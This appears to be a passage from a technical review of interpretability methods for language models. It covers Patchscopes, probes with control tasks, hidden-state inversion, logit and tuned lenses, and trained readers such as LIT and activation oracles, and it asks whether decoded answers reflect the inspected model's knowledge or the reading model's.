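In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) vary how much the reader searches while giving it the same kind of information. They recover prompts from GPT-2's vectors at all positions by gradually adjusting an artificial embedding until it reproduces the observed vector, then picking a nearby real token. With at most 250 adjustment steps per token, they recovered about 14 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps they recovered 84 per cent, and considering 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5 per cent. Someone who stopped at 250 steps might have concluded that the vectors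 had lost most of the text.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) tests the harder case of reconstructing the input from only the last token's vector in the last layer. Badger freezes a language model, trains a separate decoder on that vector, and counts the model as invertible only if about 24 hours on one H100 graphics processor are enough to find the inverse. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the decoder recovered 35 per cent of the tokens in 16-token passages, 11 per cent in 64-token passages and 5 per cent in 512-token passages.

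Badger also used 512-token passages to compare small transformers with different training. The decoder recovered 5.0 per cent of the tokens from a model trained to predict the next token, 4.7 per cent from an untrained model, and 33.5 per cent from a model trained to reproduce its input. The decoder can clearly recover more from a vector that is easier to decode, so its weakness only partly explains the low scores.

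Badger concludes that language model embeddings contain relatively little information about their input. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the information is still present when a probe or an inversion method fails. These conclusions are compatible, because Badger's is about what a trained decoder can recover within a budget, and Nikolaou and colleagues' is about what the vector identifies. Badger's finding is more relevant to Patchscopes, since a reading model doesn't search through $10^{102}$ prompts. But it shouldn't be applied directly, because Badger's decoder had to reproduce every word of a passage from the last layer, while a Patchscope is usually used to extract one or two facts from an earlier layer.

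### How strong should a probe be?

Researchers had a similar argument around 2020, when they usually read representations with small trained probes. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can learn a lookup table from them. Four labelled vectors are enough to teach it the capitals of France, Japan, Egypt and Peru. It would then score perfectly on new prompts about those countries, even if the inspected model stored nothing about capitals. Testing the probe on a fifth country would reveal the problem.

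In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They call predicting these random tags a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

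They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe identified 97.2 per cent of the real tags and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones, which it had to memorise. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the probe still got 97.2 per cent of the real tags, but its accuracy on the random ones fell to 80.6 per cent.

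Comparing layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a representation $R$ and a linguistic property $T$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound,

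$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average log-loss. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one they can train, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. The ideal solution to it is pure memorisation, which means that selecting for selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise this, because learning a language involves a good deal of memorisation too.

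But Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has an awkward result. If every vector in context is unique, a sentence's vectors contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself. We would then learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model. They assumed the vectors are unique because two vectors are extremely unlikely to coincide. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues came five years later and covers models that read from left to right, so it doesn't apply to BERT, the model Pimentel and colleagues used in their experiments.

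The experiments also show how far real probes are from perfect ones. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes and kept the best. They compared BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's vectors gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, they gave an estimated 0.13 bits less than fastText's, although the true value can't be lower if BERT's vectors identify the word, as the paper assumes. On that assumption, the best of 50 probes failed to extract information that the vectors contained. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that the field turn to "ease of extraction", which they leave undefined, though they mention that Xu and colleagues may have defined it.

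I think the two sides were mostly measuring different things. There is no reason to weaken the probe when asking what a vector identifies, but we know the answer to that question before running the experiment. If we ask instead how conveniently the vector presents a property, the limits on the probe are part of the question, and a result means little without them. On baselines, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, and randomising the representations are equivalent controls.

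Control tasks become unreliable when the probe is itself a language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompted model on random part-of-speech tags. The model got 74.48 per cent of them right, only 19.8 points below its score on the real tags, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. Another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* attributes the conflict to the mistaken assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. Each random tag depends only on the word, so any vector that identifies the word also identifies the tag.

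A Patchscope receives no labelled examples, so it can't memorise random tags. Its table of capitals comes from pretraining, and a control task that uses random tags wouldn't reveal it.

Researchers still use control tasks for trained probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to distinguish hidden representations that recover the right answer when patched from those that don't. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among representations at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUROC (the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure) than the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. So the vectors contain readable information about success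 beyond their position.

### Readable is not the same as used

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they train classifiers on brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that decoding information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. By their definition, a representation is an internal state that carries information and plays its role in the system because of that information. Decoding shows that the information is present, but not that it plays any role.

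The best defence of the dictum is that most of these classifiers are linear. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is roughly what a neuron can do, so the rest of the brain should be able to use any information that the classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers will use any difference between two conditions, including differences that the brain doesn't use. Decoding accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what an area represents. In one study, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but with only 65 per cent from V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion.

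Failing to decode information doesn't show that it is absent, either. In macaques, recordings from single neurons showed that certain areas strongly represent the identity of a face, but a classifier using brain scans of the same areas could not decode it. Despite the criticism of the dictum, *Canonical template tracking*, a later neuroscience paper, takes above-chance decoding to reveal the content of brain representations.

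Language models avoid some of these problems. Researchers can record every number in a hidden representation exactly, whereas one unit of a brain scan averages over many neurons. The argument from similarity is also much stronger when the reading model is a copy of the inspected model. If the vector goes back in at the layer it came from, the layers that turn it into "Paris" are the same layers that processed it in the original run, and they can evidently extract a capital from it. Patching a vector from a middle layer into the bottom of the reading model weakens this argument, because the lowest layers never receive such vectors in an ordinary run.

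Even in the favourable case, the result shows only that the layers *can* get the capital from the vector. The target prompt called for a description of a country, but the source prompt may have been "I flew home from France". While processing that sentence, the same layers might have used the vector to predict a full stop and never retrieved the capital. To find out whether they retrieved it, researchers have to intervene in the inspected model's own run on the source prompt.

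A vector also probably doesn't have one correct reading. The number that stands for France in the four-country example could equally well be read as "France", "the country governed from Paris" or "the only European country on the list". Different parts of the inspected model may also use the same vector differently. One attention head might copy the country's name to a later position, while an MLP block uses the vector to retrieve the language people speak there.

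We could settle the question by choosing one reader as the standard. For example, we could pass the vector through the inspected model's remaining layers with no input from other tokens, and define its meaning as the most probable output token. This definition doesn't depend on a second prompt or a training set, but it captures only which next word the vector makes most likely in isolation. In the original run, later positions could also read the vector through attention, and for a country's name in the middle of a sentence, that may be the vector's main use.

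## How can the computation after the patch add information?

The layers above the patch can add facts stored in the reading model's weights, much as they would if the target prompt contained an ordinary word in place of the vector. The target prompt and the tokens that the reading model has already generated can also suggest an answer.

### From "States" to "dollar"

Suppose a researcher runs GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, on the source prompt "United States". They take the vector at "States" after layer 3 and patch it into layer 3 of the target prompt "The official currency of x". Three layers of attention could already have added information from "United" to the vector, so it probably identifies the country. It may or may not contain anything about dollars yet.

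The standard account of what the other 25 layers do comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and described recall in three stages. First, the model adds attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then moves to the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector. When the researchers switched off ten consecutive early MLP blocks in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words among the subject vector's 50 top-scoring tokens fell by about 88 per cent. Switching off attention instead lowered it by less than 30 per cent.

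The vector for "States" has left the source run partway through the first stage. In the second run, the MLP blocks from layer 4 onward receive roughly the input they would have received if the prompt had ended in "United States", so they can carry on adding attributes, including the currency. Attention also brings in "official currency" from the earlier positions. Because the placeholder is the last token, the upper attention heads have to extract "dollar" from the same position they are writing to. (In the examples that Geva and colleagues describe, the subject and the prediction are at different positions, so this part of the trace is an extrapolation.)

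Attention heads can add facts stored in their own weights. In GPT-J, in 39.3 per cent of the cases where attention extracted the attribute, the weights of at least one head already mapped a token of the subject's name to that attribute. In GPT-2, most such heads were in layers 24 to 45 of 48, so a head can add the attribute very late in the computation.

Even just before the model extracts the attribute, it is usually not the top-ranked token in the subject's vector. With the logit lens, it ranked about 1,000th on average of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so someone who read only the first few would have missed it. Attention then moved it to first place. A reading model can raise the rank of an attribute in a patched vector in the same way, which makes a weak trace of "dollar" look like a clearly stored fact.

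Later work complicates this account. As mentioned earlier, attention contributes more to recall in Qwen-based models. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the layers that a subject's vector has to pass through before the model can answer. For example, with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer at which they could freeze Merkel's vector, copying it unchanged into all higher layers, and still get "German". Then they let the vector skip as many of the lower layers as possible, filling the gaps with vectors from a run about Bill Gates. In their illustration, Merkel's input embedding can go straight into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 can go straight into layer 8, but if the embedding goes straight into layer 5, the model answers "English".

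Most of the facts tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B required several layers to retrieve, often with unnecessary layers in between. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that could retrieve them, which was longer and reached deeper into the model than the usual set. If GPT-J has similar alternatives, patching the vector for "States" above the layers where it normally finds the currency may not prevent a lookup.

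### The target prompt and the text so far

The words "official currency" can by themselves raise the score of "dollar". In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that Pythia 2.8B answers factual prompts by adding up several contributions, each of which may be too weak to produce the answer alone. Some attention heads attend mostly to the subject and promote its attributes whether or not the prompt asks for them. For Michael Jordan, one head promotes "basketball" even when the question is about his country. Other heads attend mostly to the relation and promote many possible answers, regardless of the subject. After "has the capital city", they raise the scores of many cities.

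In "The official currency of x", heads of this second type would promote common currencies whatever vector replaces "x". A vector with only vague information about a country might then be enough to make the model output "dollar". Researchers can check for this by running the target prompt without replacing "x" and seeing which currency the model outputs. In preliminary results from Chughtai and colleagues, the heads that attend to the relation depend more on the subject in larger models.

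The reading model's own output is another source of added information. In a conference talk, Ghandeharioun and colleagues showed what Vicuna 13B generates from a vector for "Cape Town", taken at layer 3 and inserted at the bottom of the second run. After "Tell me a story about X", it wrote about a girl named Nandi living in a small apartment in Cape Town with her parents. Nobody would conclude from this story that the vector contained Nandi. After "The latitude and longitude of X", it named South Africa and gave coordinates to six decimal places, for a point nearly 600 kilometres north of the city. The coordinates are no better than the story as evidence of what the vector held, even though they look much more like retrieved data.

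In the story, the words "Cape Town" appear before Nandi does. After that, the city's name is in the reading model's context, so the model could write the rest without using the vector again. The same is true of the Diana example, where her dates and marriage come after her name. Later tokens can still attend to the patched position, but the output doesn't show whether they did. The name is therefore the part of such a description that tells us most about what the original model stored, and the correct details after it add little.

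An example from the talk shows how this affects scoring. The vector came from a passage that mentions the baseball player Thurman Munson, and the target prompt was "In their sport, the position played by x". The output began with "the Yankees' catcher". "Catcher" is correct, but when the reading model generated it, the text already contained a baseball team's name and a request for a position. Baseball has only nine fielding positions, so the vector may have needed to supply little more than the team.

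### Readers in order of computation

The logit lens does almost nothing to the vector. As a formula, with $W_U$ for the output matrix, it is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h).$$

The tuned lens first applies an affine map, $Ah^{\ell} + b$. A researcher fits $A$ and $b$ separately for each layer by running the model on many texts and minimising the squared distance between the map's output and the vector $h^L$ that the model computes at its last layer. In effect, the map is a linear approximation of the layers it skips. It can therefore add whatever those layers add on average, but it has no access to the rest of the prompt and can't perform the nonlinear processing of an MLP block.

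A Patchscope runs model layers on the patched vector. The table shows how much computation happens between the vector and the first generated token when the inspected model has 40 layers.

| Reader | Computation before the first token | Possible sources of added content |
|---|---|---|
| logit lens | output matrix | associations in the output matrix |
| tuned lens | fitted affine map, output matrix | also the average effect of the skipped layers |
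| patch into layer 35 | 5 layers, output matrix | target prompt, facts in the top layers |
| patch into layer 5 | 35 layers, output matrix | target prompt, facts in most of the model |
| patch into an early layer of a larger model | fitted affine map, most of the larger model | also facts that the inspected model never learned |

From the second token onward, a Patchscope also runs all the layers on each token it has generated.

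Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with a Patchscope that uses the word-repetition prompt. Each method predicted, from an intermediate-layer vector, which token the model would rank first at its last layer. The researchers fitted the tuned lens on 10,000 text samples and tested on 2,000 others. In all four models, the Patchscope did best from about layer 10 upwards, with a gain of up to 98 per cent in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, it did about as well as the logit lens and slightly worse than the tuned lens.

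The paper concludes that in most cases early-layer vectors contain the information for the prediction regardless of their context. But this Patchscope inserts each vector at the same layer it was taken from ($\ell^* = \ell$). A vector from layer 18 of a 40-layer model therefore passes through the same 22 layers that produced the original prediction. When the two predictions agree, it shows that these layers could produce the prediction without the original context, not that the prediction already existed at layer 18. The target prompt mattered too, because inserting the vector into a prompt of padding tokens worked less well than inserting it into the prompt of repeated words, even though the number of layers was the same.

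### What the target layer can show

Keeping the vector fixed and varying $\ell^*$ may help show where the added content comes from. If the model still outputs "dollar" when only one or two layers remain after the patch, those layers had little opportunity to add it, so the vector probably contained the currency in a nearly readable form. If the model outputs "dollar" only when $\ell^*$ is low, the additional layers after the patch may have retrieved it.

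That second inference is weak, because a late patch can fail for other reasons. A vector from layer 3 may be unlike anything layer 26 normally receives. The leftover placeholder, which spoiled the later descriptions of Paris Hilton, also interferes more at high target layers.

In the GPT-J experiment described below, Ghandeharioun and colleagues got the highest success rates with early to middle layers for both source and target, and lower rates with late target layers. They attribute the drop to the leftover placeholder, "x". Having too few layers left for a lookup would produce the same drop. Scoring only the first generated token would remove the placeholder's influence, because "x" is the last token of the prompt and the layers above the patch no longer use its old vectors. If the drop persisted, a mismatch between vector and layer could still explain it. This scoring would also miss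 many correct answers, since a fluent continuation often starts with a word like "is" or "the".

Success at a late target layer is better evidence, though not conclusive. GPT-2 has attention heads near its last layer that hold factual associations, and the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found are deeper than the usual ones. The logit lens rules out lookups in later layers, but it misses anything that the vector doesn't express in terms of output tokens.

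The source layer at which something first becomes decodable also depends on the reading model. *Layer-Order Inversion* applied Patchscopes to Llama 3 8B on four-step questions and decoded the final answer from the last token at layer 4.2 on average, but the first intermediate entity from the subject's token only at layer 5.6. It found no such inversion for two-step questions. The paper takes the earlier decoding of the answer as evidence that the model recalls the answer before it has worked through the steps. The vector may instead have summarised enough of the question for the reading model to answer it. As further support for its interpretation, the paper replaced vectors in the original run with corrupted versions and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell, which is more direct evidence because it involves no reading model.

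### Company CEOs and currencies in GPT-J

The largest comparison between a Patchscope and a probe in the original paper covers 12 tasks and 1,453 items. Each item pairs a subject with an attribute, such as a company with its CEO. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the vector at the subject's last token in GPT-J and patched it into a prompt that states the relation and ends in the placeholder. They scored the Patchscope by the lenient any-layer rule discussed earlier. For the probe, they trained a separate logistic regression for each task and layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over source layers.

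| Task | Patchscope | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| country a food comes from | 63.8 | 5.1 |
| CEO of a company | 47.8 | 5.0 |
| task done with a tool | 48.1 | 10.1 |
| outside colour of a fruit | 71.0 | 35.5 |
| currency of a country | 51.0 | 17.7 |
| phase of a substance | 91.9 | 73.8 |
| company that makes a product | 63.2 | 58.9 |
| constellation of a star | 18.4 | 17.5 |
| inside colour of a fruit | 38.0 | 37.4 |
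| position an athlete plays | 72.2 | 75.9 |
| sport an athlete plays | 46.3 | 53.8 |
| category of an object | 54.8 | 65.6 |

The Patchscope did significantly better than the probe on the first six tasks and significantly worse on the last one. One explanation is that the vectors contain many attributes in a form that GPT-J can read but a linear probe can't. Another is that the vectors mainly identify the subject, and GPT-J looks up the attribute after the patch.

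The second explanation is possible for every success because of how the researchers selected the items. They kept an item only if GPT-J answered correctly when the prompt named the subject in words. Without this filter, a failure could simply mean that GPT-J didn't know the fact. But the filter also means that GPT-J's weights can supply the CEO from the name for every remaining company, so a vector that preserved only the name could in principle have scored 100 per cent.

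The probe's low scores don't rule this out, because the probe was at a severe disadvantage. It could only give answers that occurred in its training data, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 items. Most companies on the list don't share a CEO with any other, so a probe tested on an unfamiliar company has usually never seen the right answer. In the paper's appendix, the probe scored 0 per cent on countries' capitals, presumably because each capital belongs to only one country, while the Patchscope scored 61.6. The probe has a better chance with currencies, because several countries share one. It did about as well as the Patchscope, or better, on sports, playing positions and categories of objects, where the same few answers recur. The pattern in the table may therefore depend more on how often answers repeat than on what the vectors contain.

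The results for early layers also favour the explanation that the model looks up the information after the patch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report that the Patchscope consistently beat the probe there, even though a vector from the lowest layers has undergone very little of the enrichment that Geva and colleagues describe. When Geva and colleagues averaged the input embeddings of a subject's tokens in GPT-J, only 11.5 per cent of the 50 top-scoring words were related to the subject, compared with close to 50 per cent for the subject's vector in the upper layers. They caution that reading vectors this way is only an approximation, especially in early layers, so it may miss attributes that are already there.

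Both explanations are probably right some of the time for vectors from the middle layers, since enrichment has added many attributes by then. The experiment is good evidence that a single vector often identifies a company or country well enough for GPT-J to answer a question about it. It doesn't show how often GPT-J had retrieved the CEO or the currency before the researchers took the vector.

### Answers that only the second run reaches

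The evidence that computation after the patch adds information is clearest when the inspected model fails a question in its own run but answers it correctly after the patch. This happened with some of the two-step questions from Ghandeharioun and colleagues discussed earlier. Given the whole question about the CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script, Vicuna 13B wrote a multiple-choice list of Joe, John, Mike and Jim, and picked Jim. When the researchers patched the company's vector into "The current CEO of", the model named Satya Nadella and added that he had been CEO since 2014.

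The experiment used 46 two-step questions, out of an initial 1,104, for which Vicuna could answer both steps separately. In 33 of them, the first step goes from a dish to its country. Vicuna answered 9 of the 46 correctly unaided (19.57 per cent) and 23 with patching under the any-layer rule (50 per cent). Prompting it to think step by step gave 35.71 per cent, which isn't a possible score on 46 questions, so that baseline may have used fewer.

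The extra computation helped the model give answers it had not given before, but the model may not have had to retrieve the name. Early MLP blocks add attributes to a subject's vector before the model has processed the question, so the company's vector may already have contained some trace of Nadella. The researchers also made the task easier by using their knowledge of how each question was built to put the company's vector exactly where its name belonged. The best target layers were 6 to 16, which leave more than half of the 40 layers to process the vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think late patches fail because the model has already processed "current CEO of" and can no longer combine it with the company.

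Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test, called back-patching, in *Hopping Too Late*. They gave the model a question such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", took a vector from a later layer, and ran the same question again with that vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. The prompt and the weights didn't change, so a newly correct answer could only come from sending the vector through some of the layers again. They tried this on questions that a model got wrong even though it could correctly state both of the facts needed, in this example that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Back-patching corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of these questions, depending on the model and on whether they patched the last token of "Imagine" or the last token of the prompt.

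These figures count a question as corrected if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the target layer is lower than the source layer. With so many attempts, some corrections may occur by chance because patching disturbs the model. Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching kept 100 per cent of the originally correct answers, but this is much less impressive, because an answer counts as kept if even one pair leaves it correct.

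Biran and colleagues' results also raise a question about Patchscopes. On the same questions that the model had answered incorrectly, they used a Patchscope to check whether the vectors at the last token of the prompt encoded the right answer. The Patchscope often decoded the right answer from them.

| Model | Right answer decoded by Patchscope | Right answer after back-patching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47% | 42% |
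| Llama 2 13B | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 65% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 52% | 62% |

The percentages in the two columns are very close. Biran and colleagues interpret a success in the first column as a sign that the vector encoded the answer. But back-patching shows that these models can often finish answering a question when a vector goes through more layers, as it also does in a Patchscope. In some of these cases, the reading model may have computed the answer during decoding. The percentages don't show whether both methods succeeded on the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be useful.

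Researchers disagree about why a second pass helps, but under both explanations here, the extra processing contributes something the original vector had not delivered. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model identifies John Lennon too late, in layers above those that could have supplied his spouse. If so, intermediate answers like Lennon should become decodable later in failed questions than in successful ones. This is true of four of their six models, most clearly Llama 3 8B (layer 11.9 for failures, 8.9 for successes), while the order is slightly reversed in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. *Back Attention* (2025) attributes many failures to a later stage, when the model extracts the final answer and competing candidates lower that answer's score. In that paper, giving lower layers access to vectors from higher ones improved accuracy in four pretrained models on five datasets. In *Auto-Patching*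 (2025), patching worked best with vectors from layers 10 to 12, and accuracy on two-step questions at first rose with the distance between the source and target layers.

### Reading a small model with a larger one

The reading model can also be larger than the inspected model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took vectors for well-known and obscure entities from Vicuna 7B and had Vicuna 13B describe them. For both kinds of entity, these descriptions generally matched Wikipedia better than the ones Vicuna 7B generated from its own vectors. The researchers present this as a way to inspect a small model with a more expressive one.

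The larger model may recognise entities from clues in the vectors that the smaller model can't use. Or it may recognise the same entities but have stored more facts about them. Overlap with Wikipedia doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it can increase either when a description is about the right person or when it gives more details about that person. Judging separately whether each description refers to the right entity would help, but it might not fully separate the explanations, because a model that has learned about more people may need less information to recognise one of them.

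For next-token prediction, Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted an affine map that predicts the larger model's vector from the smaller model's. The map itself may therefore add associations that only the larger model has. With such maps, the larger Vicuna matched the predicted next token in up to about 70 per cent of cases, and the larger Pythia in up to about 80 per cent.

Using Pythia 12B to describe entities from Pythia 6.9B's vectors, however, brought no comparable gain. The 12B model was also worse than the 6.9B model at describing entities when each read its own vectors. A larger reading model thus seems to help when it is already better at describing entities. If Vicuna 13B gives the correct birthplace of an obscure novelist from a Vicuna 7B vector, the 7B model has probably identified her but may never have learned her birthplace.

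## Does the text report the inspected model's knowledge or the reading model's?

When both models have learned a fact, the decoded text alone can't show which one supplied it, so researchers have taught facts to only one of them. In most of those experiments, the biographical details in the text came from the reading model's associations or from lucky guesses. The best evidence that a reading model can report something only the inspected model has learned comes from secrets that affect the inspected model's replies, such as a word the replies hint at but never include.

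### Readers trained for the task

The reading model in a Patchscope has not been trained on placeholders that contain vectors from another run. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed training it for this with latent interpretation tuning, the LIT mentioned earlier. They called the task of answering free-form questions about a model's hidden representations LatentQA, a name other researchers also use for the training data. The data consists of synthetic conversations in which a system prompt gives the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The reading model receives vectors from part of a conversation and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?". In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the vectors go into the reading model's first layer.

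Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this approach. An activation oracle receives a target prompt that names the source layer, contains one question mark as a placeholder for each vector, and asks a question. After the oracle's second layer, each vector $v$ is scaled to the length of the placeholder's own vector $h$ and added to it:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

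Only the direction of $v$ matters, because the scaling removes its original length. This method differs slightly from patching because it adds the scaled vector to the placeholder's own vector instead of replacing it. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacement, but during training the vectors at the placeholder positions became up to 100,000 times longer.

An oracle starts as a copy of the inspected model and trains on about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, it predicts the tokens just before or just after the place the vectors came from. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about topics such as sentiment, tense and truth, and 64,000 come from the LatentQA conversations. All the training vectors come from the original model, but the researchers then apply the oracle to fine-tuned versions of that model, whose new facts the oracle has never encountered.

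### The same questions without any vectors

Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. To find out whether the usual tests need such information, they gave Llama 3.1 8B only the source text and the question, without any vectors. The questions covered six of the twelve attributes from the GPT-J comparison, including countries' currencies and athletes' sports. They repeated the comparison with Ministral 8B. In each case the reading and inspected models were the same, apart from LIT's extra training.

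| What the reader used | Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy | Ministral 8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| source text only | 64% | 68% |
| LIT, vectors from all positions | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscope, one vector | 38% | 27% |

The source text did as well as LIT even though the scoring put it at a disadvantage. An answer had to appear within 20 tokens, and a chat model that answers in full sentences can easily exceed that. The Patchscope scored lowest even though the any-layer rule gave it 32 attempts per vector. Its 38 per cent average is also unstable, since it rose to 49 per cent when Li and colleagues ran the jobs one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors.

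LIT does use the vectors: it has no other access to the source text, so it must get at least the name of the country or athlete from them. But a score of 64 per cent requires only the source text and Llama's existing knowledge. Such tests can show that a vector has lost information about its text, but not that the inspected model has added any.

A reading model from another family has learned different things, which might help separate its knowledge from the inspected model's, but it may also read the vectors less accurately. When Li and colleagues used LIT to train Ministral to read Llama's vectors, accuracy fell from 79 per cent to zero on currencies and from 84 to 20 per cent on sports. Given vectors from a passage about paella in the Balearic Islands, Ministral named Japan as the dish's country of origin. The researchers acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate.

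The wording of the question can also change the answer. LIT was given vectors from a passage about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin. When the question hesitantly suggested that the currency was the forint, LIT's output corrected this to the New Zealand dollar. When the question was worded emphatically, stating that the currency must be the shekel, the output confirmed it.

### Answering from reconstructed text

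LIT could be reconstructing the source text from the vectors and then answering as any reader of that text would, a rival explanation called text inversion. To see how well this could work, Li and colleagues carried out the two steps separately. They trained one model on 8.8 million passages from web pages to reconstruct text from layer 15 vectors. A separate copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text alone.

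Reconstructions from the vectors at all positions were nearly perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. Llama's answers from these reconstructions averaged 64 per cent, the same as LIT's.

A single vector gave much poorer reconstructions, with a BLEU score of 13 at best. They tended to keep a sentence's structure but not the names in it. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Llama still named the right currency from such text 44 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the Patchscope. The Patchscope did much better on athletes' sports (73 per cent against 49) and on constellations (28 per cent against 5).

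For a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues also restricted the direct methods to the fixed pair of layers mentioned earlier, from layer 15 to the bottom of the reading model. Answering from reconstructed text then nearly always beat the Patchscope, whose average fell to about 10 per cent. But LIT did better than reconstructed text on sports, with 83 per cent against at most 76, and on positions, with 68 against at most 58, so Li and colleagues are wrong to write that reconstructed text always wins under these conditions.

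The experiment shows that text inversion is accurate enough to explain most of LIT's success on these questions, but not that LIT works this way. The inspected model might have already added the currency to the vector, and LIT might read "dollar" directly from it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to test LIT on facts that are absent from the source text and unknown to the reading model.

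### Invented people

The invented people mentioned earlier come from PersonaQA, a dataset that Li and colleagues built for this purpose. It describes 72 people by country, food, drink, music, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the inspected model on these texts. They then took vectors from the source prompt "My name is", followed by the person's name, and used target prompts such as "The favorite food of x". The dataset has three versions.

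| Version | Example | Country | Favourite sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | cricket |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | skiing |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | Zephyrball |

In the plain version, names are paired with stereotypical attributes, so the reading model can guess well from the name alone. LIT named the right country for 72 per cent of the people. After shuffling, when the inspected model had learned, for example, that Mohammad Aziz was French, LIT was right for 3 per cent. With Ministral as both the inspected model and the reading model, the score fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent.

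The researchers also compared LIT's answers for the shuffled model with the original countries, which that model had not learned, and 94 per cent matched. LIT had evidently recovered the names from the vectors and answered from the reading model's associations between names and countries.

As noted earlier, the Patchscope's scores of 24 and 27 per cent on shuffled sports and board games were probably due to luck under the any-layer rule. Two further comparisons by Li and colleagues support that explanation. All three rows below count the shuffled answers as correct.

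| Source of the answers | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|
| vectors from a model that learned the shuffled facts | 24% | 27% |
| vectors from a model that learned the original facts | 22% | 27% |
| no vectors, 32 attempts by a prompted Llama | 19% | 19% |

The second row's model had never learned the shuffled facts, yet its vectors gave almost the same scores as those of the inspected model in the first row. The Patchscope's output therefore reflected almost none of whatever that model had stored about these people's sports and games.

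In the Fantasy version, every reader scored zero on every attribute, even though the inspected model recalled between 50 per cent (board games) and 92 per cent (music) of the answers when asked in words. The zeros are hard to interpret because a reading model that has never encountered the word "Zephyrball" would have to spell it out from a vector, and might fail even if the vector held the word clearly. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are all familiar words.

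The inspected model may also never have retrieved the facts, since the prompt "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't call for a favourite board game.

### When only the reading model knows the answers

In a further test, Li and colleagues enlarged the fantasy world to 200 people and limited each attribute to at most ten possible answers. They trained the inspected model on all 200 people and the reading model on 160, then tested on the other 40. Next, they replaced the inspected model with an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on this world, and kept the trained reading model.

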